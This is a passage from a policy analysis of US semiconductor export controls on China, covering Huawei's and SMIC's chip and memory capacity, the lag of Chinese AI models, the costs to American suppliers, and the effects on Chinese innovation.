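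SMIC can fit 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC will probably not get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade. SemiAnalysis nonetheless expected SMIC to have enough capacity, so memory is the tighter limit for now.

Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Epoch AI's model shows what happens as it does. The gap in output supported by Chinese memory is the product of two things, how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it attaches to each gigabyte:

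2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

The memory shortage eases by a factor of more than six, but Nvidia's better chips cancel most of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

Counting compute in H100s understates the usefulness of chips meant for running models, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out about the H20. If Huawei's 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links far more chips together than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in its newest system, which could make up for some of the individual chips' weakness when work is easy to split among them.

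### How many months behind

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap may have narrowed recently. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

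Stanford University's AI Index measured the gap in score rather than time, and put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one (Caixin Global, 2026). A small difference in score can correspond to a long lag. On Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5.2 scores about 152, the four-month gap for open-weight models is eight points, or roughly 5% of GPT-5.2's score.

Even a gap measured in months depends on the method, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 148 in January and 153 in March, and a Chinese model scores 150 in July. The gap is six months if counted from the January model, which the Chinese model has beaten, and four months if counted from the March model, which still scores higher. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 150 in late January, which makes the gap a little over five months. Because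 developers release models at irregular intervals, scaling01 prefers this last method.

None of these series can show whether the controls widened the gap, because the comparison starts in 2023, after the first chip rules. An overall index can also hide a large gap in one ability, such as browser hacking, where Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models.

China is only months behind the United States with a tenth of the computing power, partly because matching an existing model takes less computing power than building it first. If, every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a given model, a developer seven months behind needs only about 55% of what the leader used. Chinese companies can also concentrate their chips on a few training runs, and some have trained their models on American models' answers.

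The shortage then affects other work, such as experiments and customer service. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that start-ups suffered most, and blamed weak domestic chips and a lack of capital as well as export controls. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* describes how Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers when its servers neared capacity.

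China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A lack of chips to serve customers would help explain this, but so would charging low prices and giving models away.

Developers have responded by getting more from each chip. Chan cites designs that use only part of a model for each word, and DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which lets a model skip most of the earlier text in a long document. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards similar topics, including model compression and cheaper inference. American developers can read those papers too, so the controls may have helped make everyone's models cheaper to run.

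### The Tencent model

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made the best-known early argument that the controls had failed. It cited Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and that beat several well-known open models on standard tests. According to the model's documentation, Tencent trained it on H20 chips, which were then legal to sell in China.

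Gupta and colleagues also tested how much they could have learned from the code alone. The training program used a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since 2020, and a fast networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features ruled out AMD chips, older chips and gaming cards, but could not distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100. The method could help spot restricted chips with little effort, at least until developers learn to remove such clues from their code before publishing it.

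The paper concluded that better software would keep overcoming limits on hardware. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large did show that a capable company could train a good model on the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. But it beat open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, not the best closed models of the time. The paper also describes the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to match one H100 in raw arithmetic, so the controls made training more expensive but did not prevent it.

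Washington has since restricted the H20 and then allowed sales again, but Beijing discouraged purchases, so Chinese developers had to consider Huawei's chips more seriously. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. *Whack-a-Chip* also predicted that software for Chinese chips would be China's biggest hurdle, which fits DeepSeek's experience. Chinese developers have kept their models close to the frontier with clever software, most of which still runs on American hardware.

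### What American and allied companies lost

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful study of the cost to suppliers. It examines what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or a similar list. It compares each supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

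| Outcome for affected US suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | down 2.5% |
| Market value, average supplier | down $857 million |
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Employees | down 6.6% |
| Capital investment | no significant change |

The share price figures cover 250 listings and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, and the losses total about $130 billion. Banks also lent these companies less in fixed-term loans, charged them higher interest and set shorter repayment periods.

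The suppliers cut more ties than the law required, ending 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass goods on or be listed next. Over the next three years, they did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries. A follow-up by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds holding more of these suppliers' shares were more volatile and performed worse.

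CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers only chip companies and is more reassuring. It sorts the 30 members of a leading chip share index by what managers told investors about the controls. In the two years after October 2022, affected companies raised research spending by 68% compared with the two years before, and unaffected ones by 27%. After the Huawei listing of 2019, both groups raised it by around 30%.

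CSIS does not claim that the controls caused the increase. The October 2022 rules covered AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were the ones about to profit most from the AI boom. CSIS also mentions government subsidies, the companies' strong market positions, and the fact that their best customers were still in America and Taiwan. The choice of companies adds another bias, because the index listed the industry's leaders as of September 2024, and companies that had done badly were less likely to be included.

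The two studies can be reconciled because CSIS measured a form of investment, and the New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues found no significant cut in investment, despite lower revenue and fewer jobs. A company can lose a customer and lay off staff while still protecting the research it depends on. The New York Fed result comes almost entirely from before the AI boom and from restrictions on particular buyers, so it is a poor guide to what Nvidia lost after 2022. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models larger future losses of revenue, research and jobs, and recommends keeping chip controls to a minimum. Its forecasts depend on how quickly companies could find other buyers.

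Nvidia's revenue in China was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. By spring 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Yet Nvidia's total revenue grew from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Losing China costs Nvidia little while customers elsewhere are waiting for chips. It would cost much more in a slump, and by then some Chinese developers would have moved their software to Huawei.

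ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022, before the Dutch restrictions, to about €8.8 billion in 2025. Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines and building factories for older kinds of chip, which the rules mostly allow. Crosignani and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Foreign companies that already supplied a listed Chinese buyer sold more after the listing, especially if they came from countries allied with the United States. In the early years, then, the policy cost American companies money, while some companies in allied countries profited from it.

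### Innovation inside China

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an older American rule that allows an unusually good comparison. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of 77 kinds of dual-use product if they might have a military use. It dropped 18 of them after public comments, and the rule took effect for the other 59 in 2007. The paper uses customs, research and patent records from 2001 to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

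| Outcome for affected Chinese companies | Change |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | down 89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from the whole world | down 55.4% |
| Research spending | up 49.1% |
| Patent applications | up 41.3% |
| Inventors with at least one application in the year | up 30.4% |

The control kept goods out, since other countries replaced only part of what America had sold. But the affected companies did more research, and their Chinese suppliers responded most strongly, filing 361% more patent applications related to the restricted products. The increase came mainly from private companies and grew over time.

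There are reasons to be cautious about these results. BIS chose which products to drop partly by military importance and by whether other countries sold them, so the two groups differed from the start. Beijing had also launched a national plan for home-grown innovation in 2006, which may have favoured some of the same industries. Large percentages can reflect small absolute changes, and the chance that an affected company applied for any patent rose by only 2.8 percentage points. Patent applications are also better evidence of effort than of success. Finally, many of the 2007 products were ordinary industrial goods, so the results may not apply to equipment such as extreme-ultraviolet machines, for which nobody has yet patented a workaround.

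More recent restrictions have also affected patenting in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares restricted technology fields with unrestricted ones and finds that American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in the restricted fields. No other group of applicants cut back significantly. Since patents are public, China may be learning a little less from American companies, though they may be filing less simply because they see no reason to protect inventions in a market where they cannot sell.

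*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) examines how much Chinese innovation depends on other countries' science. It links 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million research papers through shared scientific phrases, then works out which countries' papers contain those phrases. Earlier studies that used only Chinese patents with an American version covered just 1% of Chinese patents. The 2026 study suggests that losing access to American science may not hold back Chinese innovation. This finding is more relevant to visas and joint research than to chips, because chipmakers can have the scientific knowledge they need and still lack the machines.

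### Which came first

Critics say the controls have pushed China to build technology it used to buy. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes them as "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent and unified effort, citing growing factory capacity, wider use of Chinese AI processors and rising sales by Chinese toolmakers.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had decided on self-reliance long before the Huawei listing of 2019. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says the debate often ignores this history. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. Jin and colleagues note that the five-year plan starting in 2016 also made technological self-reliance a national priority.

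The controls gave private Chinese companies their own reason to want a Chinese supplier, so the defenders are right about the government but not about these companies. Government plans could not make Alibaba buy a worse chip, and nearly every company bought from Nvidia while it could. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced the American suppliers they lost with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Having more customers will also help Huawei find and fix faults in its software, which is how Nvidia's became so good.

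Beijing now plays a larger part in Nvidia's lack of sales in China. Nvidia has had American licences to sell H200s there since March 2026, but shipments have stalled, so Washington is no longer solely responsible.

The critics' argument also depends on the new Chinese industry being strong enough to matter. So far the industry has grown, but it has lost ground relative to its competitors. Even if China's memory production grows 18-fold, as in an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18% of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power this decade, but they will probably also make it a more independent rival in the next.

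### The four aims against the results

These figures are discouraging for the goal of denying chips to the Chinese military. A weapons programme that needed the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would use about 1% of what Huawei will produce this year, and the state can give the military priority. The controls may make such a programme more expensive or slower, but no public study measures how much computing power China's armed forces have.

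In October 2022 the Biden administration explicitly aimed to slow China's AI industry, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing among its goals. The controls have clearly reduced China's supply of chips. Their effect on the best Chinese models is harder to judge, and the models' lag of four to seven months does not show that the effect was small. If methods improve as fast as the earlier estimate suggests, doubling a developer's computing power saves it up to eight months of waiting for better methods. More chips might therefore have closed the whole gap, or very little of it if Chinese developers also lacked money, data or experience.

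The United States has kept its lead in chips and models, but that lead predates the controls, and the AI boom has funded most of its growth since. The controls do not seem to have damaged the research that the lead depends on. They have made American companies lose their position in China, where one of their technologies has gone from 90% of the market to almost none. This loss works against the stated aim of getting the world to adopt American products.

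Washington now has more leverage over China with memory and chipmaking machines, which China wants and cannot yet make well, than with Nvidia's chips. China also depends more than the United States on the chip trade as a whole, and Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supplies.
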